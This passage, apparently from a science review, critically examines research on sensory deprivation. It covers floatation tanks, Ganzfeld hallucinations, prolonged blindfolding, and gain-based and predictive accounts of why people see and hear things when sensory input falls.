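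The error is almost certainly in b. Average anxiety fell by 11.66 points after floating and by 7.94 after the waterbed. The difference is 3.72, which confirms c. Solving the equation for b gives about +1.74, meaning that anxiety fell by about 1.74 points less for each step towards a firmer body outline. This matches the relationship Hruby and colleagues describe in words. But the correct margin of error for b is unknown, so readers can't judge how reliable the link is. The published value of a also lies outside its confidence interval, which suggests careless copying of the figures.

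The corrected figures do not support Hruby and colleagues' claim that body boundaries "completely mediated" the effect on anxiety. The path through body boundaries accounts for 2.14 of the 3.72 points, or a little under 60 percent. The researchers treat the rest as absent because it is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval, from −4.95 to 1.79, includes both zero and the whole of the original effect.

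Other results from the same experiment make the claim look even weaker. The researchers tested four possible mediators with two outcomes, and only one of the eight pairings was significant. Within the floating sessions, people with fainter body boundaries did not have significantly lower anxiety afterwards. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since someone who relaxes and stops tensing their muscles may lose track of their body's outline.

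Anxiety fell more in the floating session than in the waterbed session, but much of that difference comes from a higher starting point. Scores fell from 39 to 25 with floating and from 34 to 27 on the waterbed. People may have started the floating session more anxious because they were about to lie in a dark tank.

The waterbed differed from the tank in clothing and temperature as well as buoyancy. People wore clothes on it, its surface was 28 °C, and the room was about 23 °C. Clothes rub against the skin and cool air makes the skin easier to feel, so either could have kept people's sense of their body boundaries clear. The experiment shows that the full floating setup weakens this sense more than an hour lying clothed on a cooler bed. To find out which part of the setup matters, researchers could have people lie naked on a waterbed at skin temperature, in equally warm air. Participants'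 expectations would still be a problem, as they were in the early isolation experiments.

### What floaters describe

Questionnaires can show that body boundaries faded, but they capture little about how it happened or what it was like. Researchers at Karlstad University in Sweden, led by Annette Kjellgren, did much of the early work on these questions. Lashgari and colleagues found 60 studies of floating published up to early 2023, of which 21 came from Sweden. Only five of the 60 were mainly about consciousness, and the average study had about 31 participants.

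In interviews that Kjellgren and two colleagues published in 2008, floaters often described a state between sleep and waking. Some saw brief sparks of light, and some reported out-of-body experiences. That phrase usually suggests seeing one's own body from the outside. In *Taking the body off the mind*, Al Zoubi, Misaki and colleagues (2021) summarize the Swedish work and give the phrase a milder meaning, difficulty telling where the body begins and ends. The drawings in the Freiburg experiment measured something close to this.

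In *The micro-phenomenology of Floatation-REST*, Hruby, Wittmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in more detail. Each person floated three times and gave an interview of about an hour immediately after the last session. Participants first drew a curve of how the session had gone and picked out a striking episode. The interviewer then helped them relive it, asking what they had felt and in what order. The researchers compared the transcripts and identified four phases.

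In the first phase, people were still clearly aware of their bodies. Most were comfortable, but some were restless, and some felt under pressure to relax. One noticed that their thighs were tense while they were trying to make something happen.

The second phase was a transition with three changes, whose order varied from person to person. People lost their sense of where they were in the tank, and one felt that they might as well have been standing up or floating face down. They felt their bodies begin to merge with the water. They also stopped trying to control what was happening and trusted the water to hold them. One of the 14 skipped this phase.

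The third phase was the altered state. People had few physical sensations and their thoughts slowed, sometimes until almost nothing was left. Many lost track of time, and a few said it had stopped. Their attention wandered to whatever came up, and they felt that things were happening to them without their doing anything. People mostly felt safe, content or happy, though two felt slightly anxious. Seven described seeing light, such as bright points or a glow around the body.

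In the last phase, people regained their sense of place and time, either suddenly or when the light and gong ended the session. The outlines of their bodies became distinct again, everyday thoughts returned, and some people felt "recharged".

Five of the 14 said they had been fully awake during the altered state. This agrees with the low sleepiness ratings in the earlier experiment, although people cannot always tell whether they have been asleep.

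All 14 participants regularly practised meditation, yoga or something similar, and the interviewer had told them that the study was about altered states. They therefore had words for unusual experiences and a reason to look for them. Hruby and colleagues argue that previous practice may not matter, partly because everyone reported an altered state regardless of background, and partly because one of the Karlstad studies had found that practice had no effect. But the interviews can't test this, because everyone in the group practised.

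The four phases also partly reflect the interview method. If an interviewer asks for the beginning and end of a striking episode, the account will naturally have a before, a during and an after. The transition is more informative. Loss of orientation, a blurring sense of the body and a feeling of letting go seem to occur there in no fixed order, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which one of them always triggers the other two.

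### Brain scans after floating

Al Zoubi and colleagues ran the first brain-imaging study of floating. They compared 24 healthy people who floated with 24 who lay in a reclining chair in a dark, quiet room. Each person had three 90-minute sessions over about three weeks, and a brain scan before the first session and right after the third.

Al Zoubi and colleagues measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. After floating, connectivity had decreased within and between the rear part of the default-mode network (a group of regions whose activity rises together during inward-directed thought) and a broad band of cortex that handles touch, movement and signals from inside the body. They suggest that floating reduces self-reflection about the current state of the body. In an exploratory analysis, people with larger decreases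 in connectivity between the touch areas and the rear of the insula also reported larger increases in serenity.

That interpretation fits what floaters describe, but the comparison with the chair does not confirm it. Connectivity fell in both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Al Zoubi and colleagues point out that the floaters had more and larger areas of significant decrease (71 against 37). However, they had chosen the nine starting points for this analysis because connectivity there had changed in the floaters, which biased the count in favor of floating. With only 24 people in each group, the study may also have been too small to detect a real difference.

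No group went without rest sessions, so some of the decrease might have occurred simply because people were having a second scan. Lower connectivity in the default-mode network also occurs when people fall asleep, go under anaesthesia or take psychedelics, which are very different experiences.

Most importantly, the scans took place after the session, while people lay in a noisy machine with their eyes open, looking at a cross. Their brain activity could have changed since they were in the dark, silent tank. The study is therefore evidence about the brain after quiet rest, and it doesn't show what the brain does as the sense of the body's boundaries fades.

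### Heartbeat and breathing become more noticeable

People in a floatation tank still feel sensations from inside their bodies. In *The Elicitation of Relaxation and Interoceptive Awareness Using Floatation Therapy*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2018) asked whether people notice these sensations more when there is little else to notice. They studied 31 people with anxiety disorders who were especially afraid of the physical signs of anxiety, such as a pounding heart. Each person floated for 90 minutes and, about a week earlier or later, watched a nature documentary for the same length of time.

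In the tank, people felt their heartbeat and breathing more strongly and paid more attention to them. Sensations from the stomach and digestive system did not increase. The researchers asked people to mark on an outline of the body where they had felt their heartbeat. Most had not felt it during the film, but after floating, many marked the chest, ears, eyes or top of the head. *Reduced Environmental Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* reports the same pattern in people with anorexia, who became more aware of their heartbeat and breathing but not of their stomach.

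Although the people who feared a pounding heart felt it more while floating, they rated the sensations as more pleasant than during the film, and their anxiety fell sharply. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that a deeply relaxed body can't also be anxiously aroused, so people may learn to associate their heartbeat with calm.

The comparison with a film somewhat exaggerates the effect. A documentary draws attention outwards, and the participants watched it sitting up. Lying in a dark bedroom might increase awareness of the heartbeat nearly as much as floating does. The evidence also consists of people's own ratings, and Feinstein and colleagues did not test whether floaters became more accurate at detecting their heartbeats. The participants may have felt more, or paid more attention to what they could already feel.

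Floating could make the heartbeat more noticeable in two ways. The simpler one is by removing stronger signals that mask it, much as a ticking clock becomes audible at night, while the signal from the heart stays the same. The other is by strengthening the signal itself. *Aquahenosis*, a preprint about altered states in the tank, includes enhanced signalling from the heart and lungs to the brain among the effects of floating.

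Feinstein and colleagues' blood pressure readings are compatible with a stronger signal. During the float, systolic pressure (the peak at each heartbeat) fell by an average of 5.3 millimetres of mercury, and diastolic pressure (the low point between beats) fell by 12.8. The gap between the two widened by about 7.5, so each beat may have stretched the artery walls a little more than usual. Nobody has shown that this is what floaters feel. Earplugs could have a similar effect when floaters wear them, because blocking the ears makes sounds from inside the body seem louder.

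Floating changes the balance of sensory input as well as the total amount. Signals from the eyes, ears, skin and muscles fall, while those from the heart and lungs continue and may take up more of a person's attention. The term "sensory deprivation" describes only the reduction. If a floater becomes calm or loses track of time, the cause could be the reduced outside input, the more noticeable heartbeat and breathing, or both.

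This also helps to explain how people in a tank can lose the sense of where their body ends and yet feel their heartbeat more strongly. That sense probably depends mainly on signals from touch, temperature and the muscles, all of which floating reduces. A heartbeat gives little information about where the skin is, so someone who can't tell where their body ends may still feel vividly that it is alive.

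The shift towards the heart and lungs doesn't happen to everyone, however. Of the 14 people interviewed in Freiburg, three became more aware of their breathing during the altered state, while two stopped noticing it. Their lungs were still sending signals, so reduced input alone can't explain the loss, which must have come from attention or from the brain's own processing.

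## What happens when the senses receive only uniform light and noise?

Unlike a floatation tank, the Ganzfeld keeps light and sound strong and removes only their structure. People see an even glow without edges or shadows, and usually hear a steady hiss or rumble. The colour of the glow tends to fade after a few minutes. Most people also see spots, lines or drifting shapes, and roughly half see something recognisable, such as a face or a fish.

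The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Metzger, one of the first people to study the effect, described it in 1930. Gestalt psychologists studied how people organise what they see into shapes and objects, and a uniform field contains nothing to organise. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Ganzfeld ESP*, the early experiments used a blank screen on a wall of the Berlin City Palace.

### Making a Ganzfeld

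The frosted goggles at McGill produced a rough Ganzfeld. Most researchers now tape half a ping-pong ball over each eye and shine a lamp at it. In *The multimodal Ganzfeld-induced altered state of consciousness induces decreased thalamo-cortical coupling*, Schmidt, Jagannathan and colleagues (2020) used orange balls because earlier work suggested people become immersed more easily in warm colours.

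Other Ganzfeld experiments use a whole space. In *The Multifaceted Ganzfeld at the Crossroad Between Visual Perception and Consciousness*, Pistolas, Quétard and colleagues (2025) seated people in front of a curved, translucent screen with five lights behind it. They argue that a space feels less restrictive than goggles and affects the whole body more. Over half of their participants had trouble judging depth, and about one in ten felt dizzy or off balance.

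The sound is usually white or brown noise. White noise has equal power at all audible frequencies and sounds like a hiss. Brown noise has more power at low frequencies, so it sounds deeper, rather like surf.

Few Ganzfelds are perfectly uniform. Someone looking at a screen can still see their own nose and eyelashes, which shift across the view whenever the eyes move. In the 1970s, researchers dealt with eye movements by placing lenses on the eyeball and connecting them to optics that cancelled each movement. This makes the Ganzfeld more uniform, but it is probably very hard to relax in.

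### Fading colour

Researchers have described the fading since the 1930s, often using the same word for different experiences. Pistolas and Wagemans, in *And then there was light in the Ganzfeld*, define three kinds:

- In a fade-out, colour and brightness gradually weaken.
- In a black-out, the field turns dark grey or black, sometimes in quick pulses.
- In a blank-out, the colour disappears and leaves a light grey or white field.

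The light reaching the eye stays the same, so the change in perception must happen in the visual system. Nerve cells there respond strongly to changing signals and weakly to constant ones. Eye movements normally keep the signals changing by moving edges across the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but a Ganzfeld has almost no edges.

If this explanation is right, colour should fade when the eyes are still. Pistolas and colleagues tested this in three experiments. Twenty-eight people looked at a red screen, 45 looked at a screen that slowly changed colour, and 67 sat in a museum light installation by the artist Jaap van den Elzen. Each session lasted 25 minutes. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and an EEG cap, and turned a dial one way when they saw or heard something that was not there and the other way when the colour faded.

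In all three experiments, participants' eyes moved less during fading than at baseline, and were already moving less two seconds before participants reported the fading. One participant had worked out the connection and could end black-outs by moving their eyes.

Some black-outs, however, may involve more than vision. One participant said, "Blackouts were when I was zoning out," and added that they had probably reported them late because they noticed them only afterwards. Pistolas and colleagues suggest a link with mind blanking, in which a person is awake but has no thoughts to report. If they are right, a black-out can be a brief gap in nearly all of a person's experience.

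The EEG recordings offer some support, since theta and alpha activity both increased shortly before people reported fading. Other researchers have found slow waves, in the theta range or below, before episodes of mind blanking. Alpha activity also increases when people close their eyes, so its rise before fading is consistent with reduced visual processing.

This evidence is weak. Nobody asked participants during a black-out whether they were thinking anything, and theta also increases when people are drowsy. The researchers also compared EEG recordings of different lengths, using four seconds before each report of fading, six seconds at baseline and ten seconds before each hallucination. In every experiment, both rhythms were strongest in the shortest recordings and weakest in the longest. The researchers adjusted for length, but they would need to compare recordings of equal length to show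 that the adjustment did not create the pattern.

A better test would be to interrupt people at random and ask what they were seeing and thinking. If people usually keep thinking during a black-out, the black-out is mainly a visual effect.

### No resting control

Pistolas and colleagues also interviewed their participants and gave them an altered-states questionnaire. More than half found the experience relaxing. About 37 percent thought the session had lasted less than 25 minutes, only four people thought it had lasted longer, and 15 percent had lost awareness of time. In earlier Ganzfeld studies, by contrast, time had often seemed to pass slowly.

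Average questionnaire scores in the three experiments were between 23 and 28, all significantly above zero. But that test is too lenient. Zero means "not more than usual", and participants can't score below it, so even a few stray marks produce a positive average.

A group that sat quietly for 25 minutes would have been a more useful comparison. Pistolas and colleagues left one out because earlier studies had already found differences between the Ganzfeld and rest. Those studies show that the Ganzfeld has some effect, but not how much of the relaxation or lost time in these experiments it caused. In the Freiburg floatation study, an hour on a waterbed also made people calmer and less aware of time. Sitting quietly is a less likely explanation for the loss of depth. The eye-movement results don't need a resting group, because they compare different moments of the same session.

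### Simple and complex images

In *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld differ in frequency* (2024), Shenyan, Lisi and colleagues recorded when images appeared during a session. Thirty people spent 25 minutes in a Ganzfeld and 15 minutes watching a screen that flickered between red and black ten times a second, with about half an hour between them. They heard brown noise in both. They pressed one key when an image appeared and another when it faded, then briefly said what it was and later drew it.

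The researchers counted colours, shapes and patterns as simple images, and anything with a recognisable subject, such as a dog or a flower, as complex. In the Ganzfeld, simple images most often began about four and a half minutes into the session, and complex images after almost 14 minutes. A second burst of simple images also came at about 14 minutes, so simple images do not stop when complex ones begin.

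Flicker produced images faster than the Ganzfeld, with simple images peaking at about one and a half minutes and complex ones at about four and a half. Flicker images were also briefer and more geometric, such as tunnels and spirals, whereas Ganzfeld images tended to be vaguer, like swirls, bubbles or shadows.

Simple images outnumbered complex ones by 11.5 to 1 with flickering light and by 4 to 1 in the Ganzfeld. An image was more likely to be complex in the Ganzfeld than with flicker, mostly because the Ganzfeld produced far fewer simple images. The exact ratios depend on how the researchers sorted the images. They counted an image as simple when participants could not say or draw what they had seen.

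Shenyan and colleagues conclude that complex images were about equally frequent in both conditions, and so depend little on the strength of the visual input. Their figures don't quite show this. According to their statistical model:

- Simple images were 5.75 times as frequent per minute with flicker as in the Ganzfeld.
- Simple images were 13.61 times as frequent as complex ones with flicker.
- Simple images were 3.87 times as frequent as complex ones in the Ganzfeld.

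Complex images were therefore about 1.6 times as frequent with flicker (5.75 × 3.87 ÷ 13.61). This difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from slightly fewer complex images with flicker to about three times as many. Flicker clearly increases simple images more than complex ones, but it is still uncertain whether it increases complex images at all.

People who reported more images in one condition also tended to report more in the other, with a correlation of 0.55. Some people therefore seem generally prone to seeing things, although they may just be quicker to press the key.

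### Sounds and expectations

People's reports in a Ganzfeld depend partly on what researchers ask about. For *A qualitative analysis of sensory phenomena induced by perceptual deprivation* (2011), Lloyd, Lewis and colleagues had 31 psychology students wear ping-pong goggles and listen to white noise for half an hour while describing their experience aloud. The researchers told the students that some people hear sounds in white noise, and asked them to concentrate on it. The students mostly reported complex sounds, including planes (ten times), water (eight) and waterfalls (seven). Some heard voices or footsteps.

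The pattern was reversed in the three experiments with screens and the light installation. Pistolas, Smets and Wagemans (2025) report in *Wave after wave* that 89 to 96 percent of participants saw things, but only 18 to 26 percent heard things. The researchers asked participants to report anything they saw, heard, smelled or felt, but presented the study as a light installation. They suggest that this framing, and the instruction in other studies to listen to the noise, could account for much of the difference. Orne had made the same point about the isolation experiments.

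Participants in these experiments heard white noise, brown noise or no added noise. The table shows how many in each group heard something that was not there.

| Experiment | No added noise | Brown noise | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red screen | 0 of 8 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Screen that changed colour | 0 of 13 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Light installation | 2 of 10 | 11 of 27 | 4 of 29 |

Pistolas and colleagues conclude that brown noise causes more auditory hallucinations than white noise, perhaps because it sounds like the sea. Only the results from the light installation support this. In the two laboratory experiments, seven people heard water in white noise and three heard it in brown noise, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

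A safer conclusion is that people rarely hallucinate sounds in a Ganzfeld without noise. Only two of the 31 people in the groups without added noise did so, and both were in a museum so noisy that participants complained it distracted them. Almost everyone saw something with or without added noise, and the noise made no clear difference to what they saw.

Some of these sounds may not be hallucinations in any strong sense. One participant knew that the sound was noise "but made sea of it", which is closer to interpreting an ambiguous sound than to hearing one that isn't there. Colour similarly influenced what people saw. In the two experiments with changing colours, 22 of 107 people saw water, fish or other sea imagery when the light was blue.

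In the light installation, 16 of 66 participants said the noise had also dropped into the background or disappeared. This could be an auditory version of a black-out, or they may have been paying attention to what they saw instead.

The Ganzfeld is probably best known for experiments on telepathy. A "receiver" spends about half an hour in a Ganzfeld, describing aloud whatever comes to mind, while a "sender" elsewhere looks at a picture or film clip and tries to transmit it. The receiver then chooses among four targets and would be right 25 percent of the time by chance. According to Wikipedia's *Ganzfeld experiment*, the psychologist Ray Hyman examined a series with a hit rate of 32 percent and found that receivers did no better than chance with still pictures. The whole effect came from video clips, where the pattern of hits suggested that visual cues had leaked. Wackermann, Pütz and Allefeld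 (2008) write in *Ganzfeld-induced hallucinatory experience, its phenomenology and cerebral electrophysiology* that this research relies partly on unsupported assumptions about the Ganzfeld state. Hit rates don't show how the Ganzfeld affects consciousness, because a receiver's images could be equally vivid whether the guess was right or wrong.

### Changes between the thalamus and the cortex

Schmidt and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people during a Ganzfeld session. The participants first had two practice sessions on other days. In the scanner, they rested with their eyes open for seven minutes, spent 25 minutes in the Ganzfeld, then rested for another seven minutes. Earplugs and white noise at about 80 decibels made the scanner barely audible.

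The researchers focused on the thalamus, which passes signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex. They measured its functional connectivity, or coupling, with the parts of the cortex that first receive visual and auditory signals. Coupling with the visual area was weaker in the Ganzfeld than at rest (p = 0.016). Coupling with the auditory area was also weaker, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). When the researchers divided the session into five-minute periods, they found that both kinds of coupling weakened over the session.

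The eyes and ears received bright light and loud noise throughout, so low input can't explain the change. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the lack of structure in the light and noise reduced the signals passing from the thalamus to the cortex. They mention an earlier study in which researchers also found weaker coupling between the thalamus and sensory areas in shamans who went into a trance to rhythmic drumming. Uniform stimulation may therefore be only one of several ways to weaken this coupling.

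The weaker correlation does not show that the thalamus was blocking signals, because it could equally mean that the cortex was sending less back to the thalamus. In an exploratory analysis, the parts of the thalamus that relay vision and hearing changed little, while the largest decreases involved other parts. If the brain were simply turning down signals from the eyes and ears, we would expect to see a clear change in those relays. But they are small, and the scanner's resolution was about three millimetres, so the scans could have missed one.

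The timing is a bigger problem. The rest scans lasted seven minutes and the Ganzfeld scan lasted 25, and the researchers moved people out of the scanner before and after the Ganzfeld scan to fit and remove the goggles. The gradual decrease could therefore come from lying still for 25 minutes, especially since coupling between the thalamus and cortex also weakens at the start of sleep. A 25-minute rest scan would help separate the effect of the Ganzfeld from that of time.

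Schmidt and colleagues also found that two parts of the default-mode network, the precuneus and the left inferior parietal lobule, became more central in the brain's pattern of connections. They measured this with eigenvector centrality, which gives a place in the brain a high score if its activity is correlated with that of other high-scoring places. The score of place i is xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the correlation between places i and j, and λ is a scaling constant. A place with a few well-connected partners can therefore outrank one with many poorly connected partners.

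The researchers read this as a sign that attention had turned inwards, which fits the network's usual role. They cite an earlier study in which people reported greater self-awareness in the Ganzfeld. But Vaitl and colleagues describe self-awareness as fading once images appear, so it isn't clear what the network change means for people's sense of self. Centrality measures how a region is connected, so a region can become more central without becoming more active.

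### Reduced vigilance and the contrast with psychedelics

Participants in the scanning study filled in the altered-states questionnaire straight after the session. The table shows some of their average scores, which can range from 0 to 100. Some of the questionnaire's scales overlap.

| Scale | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reduced vigilance | 29.1 |
| Simple imagery | 17.9 |
| Complex imagery | 16.9 |
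| Bliss | 14.3 |
| Feeling detached from the body | 13.2 |
| Changes in what one sees | 11.9 |
| Changes in what one hears | 11.9 |
| Oceanic boundlessness | 11.3 |
| Dread of losing the self | 6.7 |
| Anxiety | 2.6 |

The largest reported change was therefore reduced alertness, well ahead of imagery. People also varied a great deal. For complex imagery the spread was 25.5 around an average of only 16.9, which suggests that a few people saw a lot and many saw little. (Schmidt and colleagues label the spread as a standard error, but with 19 people and a 100-point scale it can only be a standard deviation.)

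These brain results are the opposite of those from psychedelic studies, in which LSD and psilocybin increase coupling between the thalamus and the cortex and disrupt the default-mode network. Researchers have suggested that people hallucinate on these drugs because too much unfiltered sensory information reaches the cortex. If people in the Ganzfeld hallucinate while coupling is weaker, excess sensory information can't be the only cause of hallucinations.

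This argument has a gap because nobody recorded whether or when the people in the scanner saw anything. The questionnaire asked about the session as a whole, so someone who saw a vivid face for ten seconds might give a low score for imagery. The contrast with psychedelics also comes from comparing separate studies. It would be more convincing if the same people had tried both and reported each image as it appeared.

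### Awake or falling asleep?

The hypnagogic state is the period of falling asleep, when people often see images. *The Hypnagogic State*, a review of research on these images, describes the Ganzfeld as one way to bring on this state and prolong it. If that were its only effect, researchers could learn from Ganzfeld images what happens as people lose alertness, but very little about how uniform light affects someone who is awake.

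Wackermann and colleagues reject this view, concluding from EEG recordings that people in a Ganzfeld are in an activated waking state and that their images are not hypnagogic. Part of their evidence is that alpha waves speed up about 20 to 10 seconds before people report an image, whereas they normally slow down and break up as people fall asleep. Alpha then weakens, which the researchers take as a sign that attention is shifting to the emerging image.

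Pistolas and colleagues say they replicated the speeding up, because alpha in their three experiments was fastest, on average, between 12 and 16 seconds before a report. But they searched only from 25 to 5 seconds before each report, a period whose midpoint is 15 seconds. If alpha varied in speed at random, its fastest moment would also fall at about 15 seconds on average, so the result adds little support for the speeding up.

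Miskovic, Bagg and colleagues (2019), in *Electrophysiological and phenomenological effects of short-term immersion in an altered sensory environment*, provide better evidence. In 22 people, they compared the Ganzfeld with resting with closed eyes and with watching a changing display. Alpha was stronger in the Ganzfeld than during the display but weaker than with closed eyes, and it was faster. The researchers found no sign of lower arousal. People with faster alpha reported more fading, so at least the fading doesn't seem to require drowsiness.

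But that session was short, and people may become drowsy in longer ones. In the 25-minute experiments with screens and the light installation, a third of participants mentioned feeling tired or sleepy, including 19 of the 27 people interviewed after the red screen. Participants in the scanner also had high scores for reduced vigilance. Schmidt and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pütz, Wackermann and a colleague, in which the EEG spectrum in the Ganzfeld fell between those of wakefulness and early sleep.

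Shenyan and colleagues found that sleepier people spent less time seeing things, the opposite of what we would expect if falling asleep produced the images. But this correlation seems to combine the Ganzfeld and flicker sessions, and flicker made people less sleepy while producing many more images, which could create the correlation by itself. In a further analysis, sleepiness shortened complex images in the Ganzfeld but did not change how often they appeared. Sleepy people may also have been slow to press the key or missed some images.

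The evidence supports Wackermann and colleagues' main claim that people can see things in a Ganzfeld while they are awake. Drowsiness could still cause some images, particularly the complex ones that appear a quarter of an hour into a session. Pressing keys and turning dials may also help keep people awake, so those who simply lie back and watch could be closer to sleep than these experiments suggest.

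## Why do images and sounds appear when sensory input falls?

Some of the images that people see in a Ganzfeld or a dark room appear while they are alert, so drowsiness can't explain them all. Two other explanations dominate the research, and both could be true. According to the gain account, nerve cells that receive too little input become more sensitive, until their own random firing is strong enough to produce an experience. According to the prediction account, perception always combines expectation with evidence from the senses, and expectation has more influence when the evidence is poor.

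### Raising the gain

Nerve cells tend to keep their average firing rate near a set level. Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, explain that a cell may track its own activity through its calcium level. If activity stays low, the cell can strengthen its connections or change the channels in its membrane, so that the same input makes it fire more. This raises the cell's gain, the factor by which it multiplies its input. The process, called homeostatic plasticity, takes hours to days.

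Suppose a person sees something whenever activity in a group of cells exceeds 3. Random activity in the cells averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When nothing is there, this noise exceeds 3 in about 0.13 percent of samples. Doubling the gain doubles the noise, so the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above the average. False detections then rise to about 6.7 percent of samples, about fifty times as many.

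The extra gain still helps someone with failing sight. Suppose a real object used to add 4 to the activity, and eye disease halves this to 2.

| | Sees an object that is there | Sees an object that is not there |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy eye, normal gain | 84% | 0.13% |
| Diseased eye, normal gain | 16% | 0.13% |
| Diseased eye, doubled gain | 69% | 6.7% |

(The example assumes that the noise arises before the cells multiply their input. Noise that arises later would not grow.)

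This arithmetic explains why people might see something, but not why they see a face rather than a flash. Reichert and colleagues studied that problem with an artificial neural network that could generate images as well as recognise them. They trained it on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, then gave it only blank input. Each unit in the network repeatedly adjusted its excitability, b, by

Δb = η (target activity − current activity)

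where η sets the speed of the adjustment. Activity dropped at first, and for a while the network represented nothing even though its units were becoming more excitable. Then patterns that stood for well-formed digits abruptly appeared. The rule only restores each unit's average activity, so the digits must have come from what the network had learned.

The delay resembles the hours or days that can pass between sudden sight loss and a patient's first hallucination. When the researchers blanked half of the input to a network trained on simple shapes, false shapes appeared only in the blanked half.

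Networks that received a single unchanging picture also began to represent things that were not in it, although their overall activity had started at or above average. The units for things missing from the picture were underactive, so they became more excitable. This result supports Doane's proposal from the McGill experiments that perception needs varied input, because even strong stimulation produced false images when it was monotonous.

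### Weighing expectation against evidence

*From Computation to the First-Person* describes the prediction account as a form of statistical inference. The brain combines what it expects with what the senses deliver, and weights each by its precision, meaning how reliable it is (formally, one divided by the variance). In the simplest case the result is a weighted mean:

result = (πₑ × e + πₛ × s) ÷ (πₑ + πₛ)

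Here e is the expected value, s is the sensed value, and πₑ and πₛ are their precisions. Let 1 mean that an object is present and 0 that it is absent. Suppose the brain expects an object (e = 1, πₑ = 1) but the eyes detect none (s = 0). If the eyes are reliable (πₛ = 9), the result is (1 × 1 + 9 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.1. If πₛ falls to 1, the result rises to (1 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5 because the evidence against the object is weaker, even though the expectation is no stronger.

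The formula gives a nonzero result only if the brain expects something, because when e is 0 the result is 0 at any precision. These expectations would have to be habits the visual system has learned over a lifetime of processing objects and faces. They can't be the person's beliefs, because someone who has just put on a blindfold consciously expects to see nothing.

Most people see shapes in a bright Ganzfeld, which looks like a counterexample to this account. If the strong, steady light is precise evidence that nothing is there, the formula gives a result close to 0. Supporters of the account can reply that the light is precise evidence about brightness but not about shape. Many cells in the visual cortex respond mainly to edges and changes, so a uniform field may leave them almost as inactive as darkness does. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* includes a similar idea for hearing,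 in which a person hears a voice because the brain gives too little weight to silence.

That reply is reasonable, but it makes the prediction account hard to test. If researchers infer low precision from the fact that people see things that aren't there, no result could count against the account. They would need to measure precision separately, for example by showing very faint shapes in the Ganzfeld and checking how reliably people detect them. If people still detected the shapes reliably just before they began to hallucinate, that would be evidence against the account.

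A different problem for the gain account is the timing of Ganzfeld images. The first images in the experiment by Shenyan and colleagues appeared within minutes, far too soon for a process that takes hours.

### Five days in a blindfold

Longer deprivation gives cells more time to adjust. For *Visual Hallucinations During Prolonged Blindfolding in Sighted Subjects* (2004), Merabet, Maguire and colleagues had 13 healthy adults wear a lightproof blindfold from the morning of the first day until the afternoon of the fifth. Photographic paper inside the blindfold would reveal any cheating. The participants described their experiences into a tape recorder. They still ate, walked around and went to the gym, and seven also spent hours each day learning Braille and doing other touch tasks. Another 18 people took part without blindfolds.

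Ten of the 13 blindfolded participants saw things that were not there, and none of the 18 controls did. The images usually began within the first two days, sometimes after only a few hours. One woman saw a green face with big eyes while standing in front of what she knew was a mirror. One man had trouble walking because of the "obstacles" he saw, and later saw ornate buildings of white and green marble. Participants knew that the images were not real but could not control them. In nine of the ten, the images stopped when the blindfold came off.

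Some of the images suited the situation, as we would expect from the prediction account. Besides the face in the mirror, one woman saw her moving arms leave a trail of light, and another felt that she could see the water pitcher she was pouring from. Merabet and colleagues suggest that other parts of the brain send information about the context to the visual cortex, where it organises random activity into a picture. But context does not explain the marble buildings, or the peacock feathers that another man saw.

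The control group was not ideal, because people who can see have little opportunity to notice faint images. In the Army study, soldiers who had spent only half an hour in the dark reported as many images as soldiers isolated for days. The report describes the participants as unprompted, but later mentions that the researchers had told them to report anything unusual.

Drowsiness is a less likely explanation here than in the Army's dark rooms, because many of the images appeared while people were up and moving. However, the woman who saw a splotch of light shaped like Elvis Presley had just been napping. Nobody reported images during Braille lessons or brain scans. Concentrating on something else may prevent the images, or it may just keep people from noticing or reporting them.

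### How quickly darkness changes the visual cortex

A magnetic pulse to the back of the head can make people see a brief flash, or phosphene. The weakest pulse that works is the phosphene threshold, and a lower threshold means the visual cortex is more excitable. In *Enhanced excitability of the human visual cortex induced by short-term light deprivation*, Boroojerdi (2000) measured this threshold to find out how quickly darkness has an effect. According to *Short-term visual deprivation reduces interference effects of task-irrelevant facial expressions*, Boroojerdi's participants spent three hours without light. Their thresholds were lower after 45 minutes and stayed low for two hours after the light returned. Brain scans also showed a stronger response to light in the visual cortex.

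In a later experiment, Boroojerdi's team eliminated the drop in threshold with drugs that act on the receptors for several chemical messengers, including GABA, which mainly inhibits nerve cells, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. This suggests that darkness changes how nerve cells signal to each other.

Zazio, Bortoletto and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual and Physiological Consequences of Dark Adaptation*, found no change in threshold after 30 minutes of darkness, although the brain's electrical response to strong pulses differed. This may not conflict with the 45-minute finding, since the period of darkness was shorter. But neither finding is evidence that darkness lowers the threshold within the first few minutes.

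Covering one eye has given mixed results. *Short-Term Monocular Deprivation Alters GABA in the Adult Human Visual Cortex* (Lunghi, Emir and colleagues, 2015) found that two and a half hours with one eye covered lowered GABA in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes. The change correlated strongly with how much the covered eye's vision improved. That fits the gain account. But *Monocular visual deprivation suppresses excitability in adult human visual cortex* (Lou, Madsen and colleagues, 2011) found that excitability fell when people had their dominant eye covered for 48 hours. The two eyes compete for influence in the cortex, so covering one may have different effects from covering both.

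At least one effect of losing vision appears within minutes. *Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia* describes an experiment by Nair and Brang in which sounds made 57 percent of sighted people see flashes or patterns after five minutes without vision. Existing connections between hearing and vision could explain this without any cell becoming more sensitive, if visual input normally masks their effect.

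*Cortical excitability controls the strength of mental imagery* tested 32 people and found that those with a less excitable visual cortex had stronger voluntary imagery (r = −0.43). Random background activity in an excitable cortex may interfere with an image someone is trying to form, even if it also makes unwanted images more likely.

### Sounds in silent rooms

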